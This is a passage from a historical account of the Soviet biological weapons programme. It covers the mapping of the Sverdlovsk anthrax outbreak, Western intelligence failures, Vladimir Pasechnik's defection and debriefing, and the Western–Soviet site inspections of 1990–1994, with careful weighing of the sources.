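2. **Locations.** A local politician had obtained a KGB list of the dead with their addresses. Jeanne Guillemin, a medical anthropologist and Meselson's wife, went from door to door and asked the families where each victim had worked, or whether they had stayed at home. All but one household let her in. The team then plotted the answers on a satellite map that showed individual houses.
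3. **Animals.** The team added the villages where livestock had died.
4. **Weather.** Airports report the wind every few hours to an international body in Geneva, which keeps the records. Meselson obtained those for Sverdlovsk.

Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone that ran from the military site to the southern edge of the city. Meselson recalls two exceptions, both truck drivers who could have passed through the zone. The animals had died farther south along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The zone ran parallel to a north wind that had blown shortly before the outbreak. According to Meselson, the wind had held that direction all day on only one date, which the team identified as 2 April.

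This is very difficult to explain with bad meat. Shops and farms would have spread the meat along roads and among customers, and there is no reason those customers would have been in a line that matched one day's wind. The six weeks of illness also became less puzzling, because studies from the 1950s, which researchers had since forgotten, showed that inhaled anthrax could take weeks to cause symptoms.

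Russian critics have continued to object, arguing for example that the wind blew from the north in only 2 per cent of the airport's records for that April. But a rare wind makes the finding stronger, because a chance match with it would be less likely. General Valentin Yevstigneyev, a senior Russian defence ministry official who had been a deputy director of the institute, said in 1998 that investigators had found four different strains of anthrax, which a single release could not explain. His own computer analysis favoured sabotage by someone who wanted to discredit the institute. Neither argument accounts for the map.

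The map showed where the anthrax came from but not how much had escaped. Meselson's team estimated between a few milligrams and a gram, an amount that a defensive laboratory might hold. American weapons experts thought pounds must have escaped, and one of them, William Patrick, said that he and others "hooted" at the lower figure. Smithson gives about 100 grams. The Defense Intelligence Agency had suggested up to 10 kilograms in 1986. The highest estimate is more than a million times the lowest, so none of them is a good basis for deciding what the laboratory was doing.

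Alibek said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale. He and others from the programme also explained the accident, which PBS, the American public broadcaster, attributes to a failure to put a filter back in an exhaust system. The American analysts had been right about the source and the route of infection, but their theory that a pressure vessel had exploded was probably a guess based on reports of a bang.

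### Why so much went unseen

The usual explanation for what Western intelligence missed is that biological weapons sites show few signs of their purpose from outside. This works well for Biopreparat's institutes and factories, where the incriminating evidence was indoors and the country to search was enormous, but less well for the army's test site on Vozrozhdeniya Island in the Aral Sea.

American analysts had two good reasons to suspect the island. German intelligence files from the Second World War identified it as a biological test site, and aerial photographs from 1957 showed buildings and security consistent with one. But in 1965, Smithson reports, analysts declined to classify it as a test site. The test grids looked small and badly defined compared with American ones, the airstrip was too simple, and people lived on another island three miles away. The analysts expected a Soviet test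 site to look like an American one. In 1986 the island was still only a "candidate".

According to War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, biological programmes usually become visible when states test weapons outdoors, build them in quantity and train troops to use them. The Soviet programme had reached the testing stage decades earlier, so there were signs to detect, and analysts' expectations were a larger obstacle than a lack of evidence.

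A second explanation is that Western states lost expertise. After Nixon ended the American programme and governments signed the Convention, they closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and moved or retired people who understood the weapons. Meselson describes the CIA unit he worked with in 1980 as small. The declassified record partly supports this explanation. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in a passage quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, call American intelligence for 1970–79 "meager and often of dubious value" and find it a little better in the 1980s. But they also find it thin before 1972, when the United States still had its own weapons scientists to consult, so the closures probably worsened an effort that was already weak. They add that an unknown number of reports remain secret, so the intelligence may have been better than the declassified record suggests.

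"Nuclear blindness" is the belief that only the size of an explosion matters, so a country with nuclear weapons would have little use for biological weapons. There is good evidence that governments thought this way. Smithson, citing an interview with a British inspector, writes that until Pasechnik told them otherwise, the British and American governments expected nuclear powers to do without biological weapons.

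The CIA's 1969 estimate judged that Soviet commanders were sceptical of biological weapons and would probably keep them for retaliation, or perhaps for use during a retreat. Smithson calls this "far off the mark". That is too harsh, because by her own account Soviet military leaders had lost interest in such weapons by the late 1960s, and Ovchinnikov changed their minds afterwards. The estimate was a fair description of 1969 but was out of date within about two years, and the real mistake was to go on making similar assumptions for two decades.

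Nuclear blindness helps explain why analysts in 1986 thought of biological weapons as battlefield weapons, since they assumed that nuclear missiles already filled the strategic role. It cannot explain why they did not identify Biopreparat, because they could have found the programme's buildings even if they misjudged its purpose.

Some officials may also have believed that biological weapons did not work, an impression that Nixon's decision encouraged. In another interview, PBS's *Dr. Matthew Meselson*, Meselson calls this a myth. The US Army had tested the weapons on caged animals aboard ships in the Pacific in the 1960s and judged the results very successful, and nobody he knew with knowledge of the programme thought such weapons ineffective. But he was talking about experts, and ministers and officials who had never seen the test results could easily have believed it. In 1979 a senior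 British official still described the threat as nebulous. The belief explains the lack of political interest better than it explains the analysts' errors, because the analysts plainly took the weapons seriously.

### Yellow rain and the problem of credibility

From the early 1980s the United States also accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies in Southeast Asia with "yellow rain", a poison made by fungi. A CIA estimate of February 1982 concluded that Soviet scientists had developed the toxins and helped Laotian and Vietnamese forces use them, and that chemical attacks in Laos, Vietnam and Cambodia had killed thousands of people. Wampler and Blanton write that investigators eventually found the accusations about the toxins unsubstantiated. Meselson took part in some of those investigations.

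Before that happened, the charge had spread to other analyses. Another secret CIA estimate treated the violation as established and considered its implications for arms control and European opinion. The 1985 memorandum used yellow rain as proof that biological attacks are hard to detect and document, which turned the weakness of the evidence into a point in its favour. The public booklet of 1986 put the accusation on its opening page, before any of the better evidence, so readers who had heard the doubts about yellow rain had reason to distrust the rest.

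Wampler and Blanton think the weakness of the yellow rain case probably strengthened Meselson's doubts about Sverdlovsk, since both claims came from the same agencies. He was already sceptical in 1980, so the yellow rain case cannot have created those doubts. Its weakness mainly made it harder for the agencies to persuade others of what they did know, and it does not explain what they failed to discover.

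Smithson also concludes that Western agencies "missed and discounted" valid signs of the programme. The Sverdlovsk case gives only limited support for the claim that they discounted them. It was reasonable for the CIA to be cautious about the first émigré in October 1979 and to take the story seriously by late January 1980, when other sources had begun to confirm it.

A stronger example may be an unsigned memorandum of September 1992 from the State Department's files, which Wampler and Blanton include. Whoever wrote it had spent years collecting information from former Soviet citizens who had worked in the programme. They described how Moscow had moved weapons research into civilian institutes in the 1970s and put the institutes under a directorate called Biopreparat. If some of them said this before October 1989, an American official had heard of Biopreparat before Pasechnik left, and nobody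 had acted on it. But the memorandum was written three years after his defection, and without dates for the interviews it cannot show that officials ignored a warning.

### Was it an intelligence failure?

A contributor to War on the Rocks calls the record of most intelligence agencies on biological weapons "dismal" and argues that they failed to identify or characterise the Soviet programme correctly. Koblentz (2009), a scholar of biological weapons, agrees that agencies have often overestimated or underestimated such programmes, but thinks American intelligence on the Soviet one was "better than commonly understood".

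Koblentz is right about the programme's existence, which the United States identified and publicly asserted. The 1985 memorandum is the best evidence for this view, because it recognised that civilian factories could replace a stockpile. Biopreparat's managers were worried enough to begin preparing for foreign inspectors in 1988, a year before anyone defected.

The critics have the better case on almost everything else. The analysts underestimated the size of the programme, misunderstood its purpose and publicly named the wrong organisation. The agencies also presented the Sverdlovsk and yellow rain charges with similar confidence, but only the Sverdlovsk charge survived investigation. Koblentz points out that every American allegation about Iraq's biological weapons activities before the 2003 invasion proved to be wrong. A minister who read the Soviet file in 1988 would have found a true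 conclusion in it, but would have had little way of knowing it was true.

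## What Pasechnik revealed in 1989 and how it was checked

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of Biopreparat's Leningrad institute, defected in October 1989 and became a source for British intelligence. He had read Biopreparat's secret orders and carried some of them out, but he knew far less about the army's own laboratories and had no clearance for war plans.

### The director and his institute

Pasechnik trained as a physicist at the Leningrad Polytechnic Institute and then studied the biological uses of polymers, which are long chain-like molecules. He wanted to develop new antibiotics, according to his New York Times obituary, *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected* (Saxon, 2001). He was offered his own institute, with an unlimited budget for Western equipment and the freedom to recruit the best people available. Its staff grew to about 400.

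He told Urban that the institute began serious work only in 1980, after years of bureaucratic battles over staff, equipment and property. Nobody told him directly what it was for, and he learned its aims from top-secret documents he received as director. The Times' *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001), another obituary, adds that he grew suspicious when the army posted biological warfare officers to the institute.

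From 1983 to 1985 the institute worked on tularaemia, a debilitating disease that people can catch from rabbits. In 1984 Biopreparat's council ordered very intensive work on plague, to start in 1985. The Leningrad staff used harmless vaccine strains, and a Biopreparat site at Obolensk, near Moscow, handled the dangerous bacteria, so Pasechnik had to know something about the work there. He also knew that the centre at Koltsovo in Siberia worked on viruses and that the programme tested its products on animals on the island in the Aral Sea, and few people below headquarters could have known how all four sites were connected.

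Published accounts disagree even about where Pasechnik was born and how his parents died. Urban calls Leningrad his native city and says his father died in the war with Finland. The obituaries give Stalingrad as his birthplace, and The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons* says both his parents died in the fighting there. These discrepancies are a reason to prefer what Pasechnik said himself to what others later wrote about him.

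### Why he turned against the work

According to The Times, Pasechnik at first accepted the work because he thought the Soviet Union had to keep pace with the United States. When he no longer believed that, he tried to move his institute towards medicine. He had a new compound that he hoped would treat cancer, but the authorities refused to let him test it and used it in the plague work instead.

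Pasechnik began planning to defect in 1988, by Saxon's account, although the government had never let him travel abroad. Besides the disgust he described to Urban, he said he wanted to help stop the programme. He said that many of his colleagues were cynical about it, and that they had well-paid jobs and saw no reason to change.

These motives probably made Pasechnik a willing witness, but not necessarily an accurate one. The British had to allow for the possibility that he might exaggerate the programme because he wanted it stopped, or overstate his own importance because he was asking for asylum.

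### Toulouse, Paris and a safe house

Pasechnik got his chance to defect in the summer of 1989. He was also general manager of a production organisation called Farmpribor, which gave him a reason to visit France. He volunteered to complete a deal with a French maker of laboratory equipment, and his superiors let him go to Toulouse to sign the contracts as a reward for past work.

Saxon writes that Pasechnik telephoned the British embassy in Paris instead of signing. In The Times' version, he escaped from his KGB minder and went to the embassy in person. He may well have done both. *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006) reports that British intelligence verified his identity within a few hours, flew him to England and put him in a safe house. His wife, two sons and stepdaughter were able to join him only later.

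Two accounts don't mention France. Urban wrote that Pasechnik defected on a business trip to Britain, and The Irish Times says he was attending a scientific conference. The evidence for France is much stronger, because Alibek, who approved the journey from Moscow, also remembered an invitation from a French company. Urban's version is still puzzling, since he had interviewed Pasechnik. Perhaps somebody wanted to keep the Paris embassy out of the story in 1993, but that is only a guess.

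Sources also differ on when the public first learned Pasechnik's name, but the correct date is January 1993. Urban named him in The Spectator on 23 January and said that the British press had never done so before. Saxon likewise says that the British government allowed him to speak in early 1993. Zilinskas says that a British newspaper identified him in 1994, and cites the journalist James Adams, who published a book that year with a chapter on Pasechnik's story. The government therefore kept its source anonymous for a little over three years.

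Pasechnik stayed in Britain for the rest of his life. He worked for ten years at a government microbiology centre in Wiltshire and then founded a company to develop treatments for tuberculosis and other diseases. He died of a stroke in November 2001.

### The debriefing

The main first-hand witness to the debriefing is Christopher Davis, a doctor on the Defence Intelligence Staff, which analysed intelligence for the British Ministry of Defence. He described the debriefing in the late 1990s in *Dr. Christopher Davis*, an interview for an American television documentary by Frontline.

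Shortly after Pasechnik reached Britain, Davis and his superior received a one-page message about him. Davis says his "heart sank" as he read it. Specialists had been arguing about whether any Soviet programme would be tactical, for use on a battlefield, or strategic, and Davis learned from the message that at least a large part of the programme was strategic.

Davis and colleagues from several other fields then questioned Pasechnik for months. Zilinskas says the debriefing lasted several years. Both could be true if the first months were intensive and the analysts later went back to him with new questions. The main conclusions can't have taken years, because the British and American leaders acted on them the following spring.

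Davis's memory of what Pasechnik changed is valuable, but he had reasons to remember it as a vindication. He and his colleagues had already decided by the mid-to-late 1980s that the Soviet Union had a substantial secret programme, and academics had criticised them for it before Pasechnik proved them right. Davis also coined the phrase "nuclear blindness" for the governments that had not listened.

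### What was new

Davis says Western analysts already knew "quite a lot of the bones" but had little detail, especially about weapons. Pasechnik could explain that several apparently unconnected civilian institutes had the same owner and purpose, and how Biopreparat divided the work among them.

Pasechnik also told Urban that Biopreparat had 25,000 employees and a budget of 100 million roubles a year in the 1980s. His employee count is about a fifth lower than the 32,000 later given by Alibek, who had worked at headquarters. That is reasonably close for a man who ran one of forty or more institutes.

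Davis's *Nuclear Blindness* (1999), an article on the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, puts Biopreparat's budget for its first fifteen years at 1.5 billion roubles, exactly fifteen times Pasechnik's annual figure of 100 million. Davis may have calculated the total from Pasechnik's figure. If so, it is not an independent estimate, and it would be too high for the early years, when the institutes were still being built.

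Pasechnik's account of plague attracted the most attention. Newspapers wrote of a "super plague", and The Irish Times says that by 1987 the Soviet Union could make 200 kilograms of it a week. But Pasechnik told Urban that the attempt to make plague resistant to antibiotics had not succeeded by the time he left. Saxon reports a more limited success, a form of plague that could survive outside the laboratory. When Frontline asked Davis whether a super plague existed, he said it was very difficult to tell, and that the Soviet scientists either had it or were close.

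The safest conclusion is that Pasechnik gave direct evidence of a serious attempt to make plague a better weapon. His figure for weekly tonnage is weaker evidence, since he had worked on equipment and processes but had never run a production plant.

Obituaries also credit Pasechnik with revealing work on smallpox, Ebola and Marburg virus. Urban's 1993 article lists haemorrhagic fevers and Venezuelan encephalitis among the viruses at Koltsovo, but not smallpox. Alibek had published his memoir by 2001, when the obituaries appeared, so they may credit Pasechnik with some of what Alibek disclosed.

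### Where "ten times larger" comes from

Nearly every short account of the case includes the claim that Pasechnik revealed a programme ten times larger than Western estimates. The Federation of American Scientists presents this as a comparison with what American and British intelligence had believed. CounterVortex's *Biopreparat*, a later web article, presents it as something Pasechnik told the British. He could hardly have made the comparison without knowing their secret estimates, so it must have come from someone on the Western side.

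The multiple of earlier estimates does not come from Davis, at least in public. He describes a huge and expensive network in the Frontline interview, and he says in his article that the programme dwarfed the old American one, but he gives no such multiple. Urban and the obituaries in The Times and the New York Times don't give one either.

It is also unclear what the claim means was ten times larger. If it means the number of people, the earlier Western estimate would have to have been about 6,500, and the people who repeat the claim don't cite such an estimate.

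The claim that the program was ten times larger than suspected is more accurate for the number of sites. American reports of the 1980s had identified at least seven military facilities, and Biopreparat had between 40 and 52 establishments of its own, which made the whole network seven or eight times as large as the one the analysts had listed. That ratio overstates the surprise, because some of the 52 were garages and workshops, and the CIA had already suspected in 1985 that unnamed civilian factories were involved. "Several times larger" is a fair description, but "ten times" implies a measurement that nobody made.

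### From the battlefield to cities

The program's strategic purpose mattered more than its size. In *Nuclear Blindness*, Davis says Soviet planners sorted diseases by target. Tularaemia was for the battlefield and anthrax for the areas behind it, while plague and smallpox, which spread from person to person, were for cities.

By that scheme, Pasechnik's institute had changed from one kind of weapon to the other when the council ordered it to move from tularaemia to plague. Plague made little sense to him on a battlefield because, he told Urban, a battle could be won or lost before the disease made people ill. He thought that plague used against a city of 100,000 people would kill about half of them and cause national panic. He also said that the council had discussed releasing disease covertly, through special forces or terrorists, so that the government could deny it.

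Pasechnik's evidence about how the weapons would be delivered was more mixed. His institute had studied cruise missiles, which suit distant targets, but also biological shells, which sound like battlefield weapons. He thought the weapons were meant for cities partly because he doubted that the shells would work. The view that the weapons were strategic therefore rested on the choice of diseases, some of the equipment and discussions in the council, rather than on a plan of attack he had seen.

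Pasechnik gave good evidence that the Soviet Union was developing weapons suited to attacks on cities. He could not show which cities, or whether any commander had a serious plan to use the weapons. He could not have seen such a plan, since even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance. Zilinskas writes in his 2016 history that the managers often learned about military decisions from military scientists who talked while they worked together or relaxed.

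### How analysts could test him

Confirming Pasechnik's identity took hours, but checking his claims took much longer. The Irish Times reports that analysts treated his information with caution at first because little was known about him in the West. Davis describes the questioning only in outline, but we can work out which tests the questioners had and how useful each was.

The obvious check was to compare Pasechnik's account with existing fragments of intelligence, and it fitted them well. He confirmed the military interest in genetic engineering and the tests in the Aral Sea. His description of Biopreparat also filled a gap in the CIA's 1985 memorandum, which had described civilian institutes and factories without identifying an organisation behind them.

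Some of this agreement proved little, though. The Defense Intelligence Agency had published its suspicions about the Aral Sea island and genetic engineering in 1986, so a fabricator could have read them. Analysts who already believed in the programme were also likely to welcome a man who agreed with them. His contradictions of the published American view were more informative, because an impostor who wanted to please would have had no obvious reason to say that a civilian organisation did much of the work or that its purpose was strategic.

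His technical knowledge was harder to fake. A director could explain why his laboratory used vaccine strains, who supplied it, how long it had waited for equipment and which experiments had failed. These details have to fit together, and a specialist can ask about any of them without warning. Pasechnik also knew his colleagues' roles. He later told Urban that Yevgeny Sventitsky, who succeeded him as director, had run the institute's chamber for explosive tests, and that a deputy director, Yevgeny Vinogradov, was the key man in its military research.

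People from different fields questioned Pasechnik for months, which also tested whether his account was consistent. A liar would have had to remember what he had told each of them. But consistency is better evidence of honesty than of accuracy, since an honest man can repeat a mistaken rumour for years. Consistency could therefore support what Pasechnik said about his own laboratory much more strongly than what he had heard about a factory in Kazakhstan.

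Moscow might also have sent Pasechnik with a false story. The FBI had once done something similar, using a double agent to persuade the Soviet Union that a secret American programme existed. But Moscow would have had little to gain in 1989 from falsely confessing to breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. The confession would have damaged Gorbachev's arms control policy and invited demands for inspections.

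None of these tests let the British look inside a building. They could use the names and locations he gave to re-examine satellite photographs, as American analysts had done after the first reports from Sverdlovsk. But a photograph could confirm only that an institute was where he said it was. Western experts did not enter his old institute until January 1991.

The Russian government gave stronger confirmation in 1992, when its foreign ministry declared to the United Nations that offensive research had taken place at several sites, including Leningrad, Obolensk and Koltsovo. When Urban visited the Leningrad institute that December, its managers still denied its involvement. Sventitsky told him that the institute had never had any direct contact with making biological weapons, even after Urban pointed out that officials in Moscow had admitted its role. Another scientist there whispered to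 Urban not to believe Sventitsky.

### What he could not know

The largest gap in the defectors' accounts was the army's part of the programme. Zilinskas wrote in 2006 that all the defectors and other witnesses had described only the nominally civilian side, and that the Ministry of Defence ran the larger and more important part in strict secrecy. Most estimates give the civilian organisations several times as many staff, so it is doubtful that the military part was larger, but it was arguably more important because the army controlled the programme and would have used the weapons.

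Pasechnik also inferred, from the way the Soviet system worked, that many high officials must have known what Biopreparat was for. The inference was sensible, since he had spent his career in that system, but it was not evidence that any particular minister knew. A debriefer who recorded it as fact would have overstated what Pasechnik knew.

The same caution applies to the programme as a whole. Alibek and Handelman say that Alibek gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of it in 1992. Alibek had an interest in saying so, but the claim is consistent with what Pasechnik's job would have let him see.

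### From Whitehall to the White House

Davis says the analysts' papers went through the British government "right the way up to the very top", and that the Americans joined in extremely early. Hoffman also reports that Britain quietly shared the revelations with the United States.

The information did not lead to immediate action. President Bush did not raise the subject when he met Gorbachev at Malta on 2 and 3 December 1989, about five weeks after Pasechnik defected. The Berlin Wall had fallen in November, and the two men had the future of Germany to discuss. Analysts had also only begun to question Pasechnik, and Bush would have been relying on his word to accuse Gorbachev of a major treaty violation.

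Davis says that Bush and Margaret Thatcher had authorised a joint démarche by April 1990, about six months after Pasechnik went to the embassy in Paris. Their ambassadors delivered it in Moscow on 14 May.

The papers that would show how Thatcher learned of it are mostly still secret. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Soviet Union (Prime Minister's visit to the Soviet Union, June 1990)* (2016) lists a Foreign Office briefing on biological weapons dated 1 June 1990, a week before she flew to Moscow. On 6 June her foreign affairs adviser, Charles Powell, listed the subject among the points for her meeting with Gorbachev. These papers prove that she had been briefed by June, but the démarche came earlier. Powell's *Bilateral with the Foreign Secretary*, a note released in 2019, also covers the Soviet biological warfare programme, but the catalogue entry doesn't say when the note was written.

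The government has withheld her office's file on biological and chemical weapons policy covering January 1989 to May 1991, and another on relations with the Soviet Union in April and May 1990, which officials are due to reconsider in 2027. Until the files are released, the account of the months before the démarche depends mainly on Davis.

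## Confronting Moscow and inspecting the sites, 1990–1996

Because of Pasechnik's evidence, Western experts visited four Biopreparat institutes fifteen months after he defected. They never gained access to the army's main laboratories, which are still closed to outsiders.

According to David Kelly's *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002), British and American analysts had long suspected the programme, but it took Pasechnik to make the case credible enough for senior politicians to act on. Kelly was a British weapons expert who took part in the inspections. He was hardly neutral, but he gives the fullest public account of them.

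### How Moscow prepared its answer

Within two months of Pasechnik's departure, Soviet officials were arguing about what to admit. Vitaly Katayev, who worked for the Central Committee, collected many of the related papers, and Hoffman later obtained them.

A draft note of 19 December 1989 records a high-level decision to keep blaming the Sverdlovsk deaths on natural causes, though it also hints that the military compound was involved. On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry tried to be slightly more open. It sent fifteen people a draft resolution that proposed telling the West the accident was under investigation and offering to exchange some information about biological weapons with the Americans.

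Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected five days later, writing that there had been no accident at the compound and that an exchange would contradict every Soviet statement that the country had never had biological weapons. The next day, Deputy Foreign Minister Viktor Karpov withdrew the passage, calling it "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Katayev and a colleague complained that Karpov had no right to disclose such information, even to the people on his list.

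This quarrel took place four months before the démarche, so Yazov was not replying to it. His second argument implies that the Soviets had something to hide, because an exchange of information could not otherwise have contradicted their denials.

### The démarche and the denials

On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors, Sir Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, delivered the joint démarche in Moscow. They told Shevardnadze's first deputy, Alexander Bessmertnykh, that they had information about a large, secret Soviet biological weapons programme, and he took detailed notes.

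The Soviet reaction also fits that date better than Leitenberg's mid-March. Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, wrote to Gorbachev and Shevardnadze about the programme on 15 May, at Gorbachev's request. If Leitenberg's date were right, Gorbachev would have waited two months to ask, which is hard to explain.

Zaikov's letter gave a very selective history of the programme, and Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials were lying to their own president as well as to foreigners. Leitenberg says the Politburo documents prove "with absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew about the illegal programme. Hoffman is more careful and thinks Gorbachev's role before 15 May is unclear. On either view, Gorbachev had been told something by that date, so he was not ignorant of the programme when he later denied it to Bush, Thatcher and the American secretary of state, James Baker.

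Baker raised the subject on 17 May, in the back of Shevardnadze's limousine, with only two interpreters present. They were on their way to a monastery at Zagorsk, where the Soviet army also had one of its main centres for work on viruses. Baker handed over a short paper on what the United States knew. Shevardnadze replied that he didn't think it could be so but would check. Zaikov had written to him about it two days earlier.

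Bush spoke to Gorbachev privately about the programme at Camp David on 2 June, and Baker gave Shevardnadze another paper in July. At the end of that month officials met twice in Zaikov's office to draft Shevardnadze's reply. His talking points for 1 August include the sentence "We have no biological weapons." In his memoirs Shevardnadze alluded to the episode as an unpleasant story he did not intend to tell, and added that lying is always unproductive.

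Leitenberg thinks Gorbachev was too weak to take on the army. He was losing Eastern Europe, several Soviet republics wanted independence, there were food shortages in Moscow, and he had begun to rely on hardliners. Western leaders also held back because they didn't want to make his position worse. Their approaches persuaded Gorbachev to invite British and American experts to visit Biopreparat, but did not close the programme.

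### Choosing the four sites

The British and Americans chose four institutes that Pasechnik knew well and about which they had recent, detailed information. They were his own institute in Leningrad, the microbiology institute at Obolensk, the virus centre Vector at Koltsovo in Siberia, and an immunology institute at Chekhov, south of Moscow.

The two sides first had to negotiate the number of sites, where each site began and ended, the size of the team, the length of each visit, what the visitors could record and which vaccinations they needed. The talks gave Biopreparat months to clean the buildings and rehearse its cover stories, which Alibek had been preparing since 1988.

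The visits took place over two weeks in January 1991. Christopher Davis, who had helped debrief Pasechnik, was on the team and described the restrictions to Frontline. The visitors had a fixed time at each site, and their hosts used up much of it on long speeches. A Soviet official took any photographs they wanted, and nobody could use a video camera. The visitors couldn't examine documents, and the two sides argued about whether the visitors could take samples.

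### The dented door at Obolensk

At Obolensk the hosts kept the visitors out of the plague laboratories and some of the test chambers, saying the rooms were under quarantine. Davis's group did reach a room with a large six-sided steel chamber. It was dark inside, and when Davis asked for a light, his hosts said the bulb was missing or the switch was broken.

A colleague passed Davis a small torch. One of the Soviets seized Davis's hand and held it for several minutes, apparently believing that the torch was a secret sampling device. Davis had to tell him, through the interpreter, that this was an official mission approved by the Soviet president.

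The chamber had a double door like a submarine's, and heavy dents covered the inner layer of steel. Davis asked what had caused the dents if nobody had been setting off explosions. His hosts said the door had not fitted properly, so the workmen had used a hammer.

Davis saw a very strong chamber, a dented door and signs that someone had tidied up, but he did not see a weapon or a test. The dents are good evidence of explosions, because a hammer is a poor explanation for them and an ordinary laboratory does not need a submarine door. Explosions inside a sealed chamber at a microbiology institute are good evidence that scientists were studying how bombs spread microbes.

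It was harder to show from the chamber alone that the Soviets meant to build such bombs, because a defensive laboratory might run similar tests to find out what an enemy's weapon would do. To determine what the tests were for, the visitors depended on what Pasechnik had said about the plague work.

### Smallpox questions at Vector

The most serious incident of the four visits happened at Vector, in Koltsovo. Kelly writes that technical staff admitted to doing research on the smallpox virus, which Vector had no right to hold, and that senior officials then contradicted them.

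Davis remembers what seems to be the same incident a little differently. His hosts had been talking about cloning the DNA of a smallpox strain. When he asked whether they had smallpox there, they said no. The tour then stopped, and his group waited in a room for an hour or more while the staff made telephone calls, presumably to ask their superiors what to say.

If Davis's version is right, the staff may have admitted less than Kelly suggests, since a laboratory can work on pieces of a virus's DNA without having the live virus. But somebody could have given an answer that simple without an hour of telephone calls. The visitors also learned of research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in a chamber for testing airborne particles. The officials could not properly explain this research.

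Davis told Frontline that the test chambers convinced him that Vector was working on smallpox as a weapon. But a chamber doesn't show which virus its owners put in it, and he acknowledged that others confirmed the work only later. The conflict between the technicians and their superiors was better evidence from that day, because someone who worked there had departed from the script and briefly served as an inside source.

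This may also have been the visit's main discovery, because Urban's list of the viruses that Pasechnik had reported at Koltsovo did not include smallpox.

### What the visitors could conclude by themselves

Many of the other things the team saw could have had civilian or military uses. Vector had a system for modelling how airborne particles travel over hills and towns, which would help in planning an attack. The staff said it was for tracking pollution from chimneys, and it could have done that. At Pasechnik's old institute the hosts described the test chambers as equipment for agricultural projects and said that some sealed grinding machines were for salt.

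Pasechnik could tell the visitors which of these explanations were false because he had been the director. Without him, they would have seen very well-equipped laboratories and heard odd stories. They might have concluded that the staff were hiding something, but it could have been defensive work or commercial secrets.

Pasechnik's help also risked biasing the inspectors. People who have been told that a building is a weapons laboratory are likely to find it sinister, and Davis said that Obolensk felt "ominous" as soon as they walked in. He also noticed guns on the wall of a guardroom at the immunology institute. These impressions add little, because many kinds of Soviet institutes had guards. The dents and the contradictory answers are much better evidence because they would have seemed suspicious even to someone who had never heard of Pasechnik.

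The visitors left more suspicious than when they arrived. Their reports are still classified, so the public evidence comes mainly from the memories of Kelly and Davis, who both already believed the programme existed before they went.

### The Soviet team in America

A Soviet team toured four American sites in December 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up. Three were military sites that had contributed to the American offensive programme before 1969, and the fourth belonged to a company that made vaccines for the armed forces.

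At Pine Bluff, in Arkansas, the team saw dilapidated storage bunkers, old fermenters and derelict lines for filling weapons. At Fort Detrick, in Maryland, some small-scale production equipment remained, and the test chambers were only partly dismantled. The outdoor test grids at Dugway, in Utah, still worked. The Soviet side therefore claimed that the United States had a mothballed weapons capability.

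Davis, who went with them, calls this nonsense and says the Americans could not have restarted the programme within months. He thinks some of the team were convinced, and one member, Alibek, did change his mind. But others apparently advised Yeltsin to keep something in reserve.

Kelly regards the Soviet claim as an obvious attempt to match Western accusations, and he is probably right. Still, the Soviet visitors faced a real difficulty, because a rusting fermenter is evidence that a country once made weapons, but not that it has given up the idea. The Western team had faced a similar problem in January, but they had Pasechnik to help them. The Soviet team had no comparable American defector, and Leitenberg found that Soviet intelligence had never found the secret American programme it believed in, because there wasn't one.

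### Yeltsin's admission

Yeltsin stopped in Britain early in 1992 on his way to the United States and raised the subject himself. According to Davis, he told British leaders that he had discovered the programme was still running and felt that Gorbachev had deceived him. He promised to dismiss the people in charge, close the sites and find the scientists useful work. He then admitted publicly, under American pressure, that an offensive programme had existed and had continued until March 1992.

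Yeltsin's statement carries a lot of weight because it exposed his own country to the charge of breaking a treaty, although he stood to gain by blaming Gorbachev and was no expert. He mentioned research on how various substances affect human genes, which Davis found chilling because it might have meant genetic weapons. A Russian general later said the remark had been a mix-up. A politician's passing remark cannot settle the question of genetic weapons, but Yeltsin's basic admission was clear and agreed with what Pasechnik and the inspectors had reported.

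Yeltsin seems to have thought he could end the programme by decree. Leitenberg says Yeltsin did not dismiss the officials who ran it, including those who had advised him in January to keep it going. Britain and the United States received new information from defectors that summer, some of it about Pasechnik's old institute, and on 22 August they delivered another démarche. Alibek had not yet left Russia, so the information must have come from other defectors.

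### The Trilateral Statement

Senior American, British and Russian officials met in Moscow on 10 and 11 September 1992 and issued the Trilateral Statement on 14 September. Russia said that it had stopped offensive research, dismantled experimental production lines and closed its test site. According to the State Department's announcement, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, Russia had also cut the staff of its military biological programmes by 50 per cent and their research funding by 30 per cent.

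Russia agreed to accept visits to any non-military biological site at any time, as long as the visitors respected commercial secrets. Leitenberg writes that it also committed to opening the Defence Ministry's sites. The three governments did intend this, but they left the terms to a working group, which was to arrange such visits "on a reciprocal basis". Russia could therefore delay access by arguing about the terms.

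Other working groups were to consider cooperation on defence, the conversion of weapons plants and the exchange of information about past programmes. According to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, experts would jointly check biological sites for equipment or excess capacity that did not fit the sites' stated purpose. This task looked especially useful because it would have directly tested the reserve factories, which had far more capacity than their civilian work required. Apart from the visits to non-military sites, the three governments carried out none of these plans, mainly because they became absorbed in arguing about military ones.

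The process began in November 1992 with an inquiry into Pasechnik's institute that Yeltsin had ordered. A panel of senior Russian academics was supposed to investigate while British and American experts observed, but Kelly writes that the observers asked the questions and the investigators watched. The panel concluded that the institute was not currently doing anything improper, but avoided the question of what it had done before.

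### Why the visits stopped

The three countries then exchanged a few more visits. The table below also includes the visits of 1991, which took place before the statement.

| Date | Visitors | Sites | Military sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | British and American | Chekhov, Obolensk, Koltsovo, Leningrad | None |
| December 1991 | Soviet | Dugway, Fort Detrick, Pine Bluff, a vaccine contractor in Pennsylvania | Three |
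| October 1993 | British and American | Pokrov, Berdsk | None |
| January 1994 | British and American | Omutninsk, Obolensk | None |
| February 1994 | Russian | Two sites owned by the drug company Pfizer, an animal disease centre | None |
| March 1994 | Russian | Evans Medical, a vaccine company in Liverpool | None |

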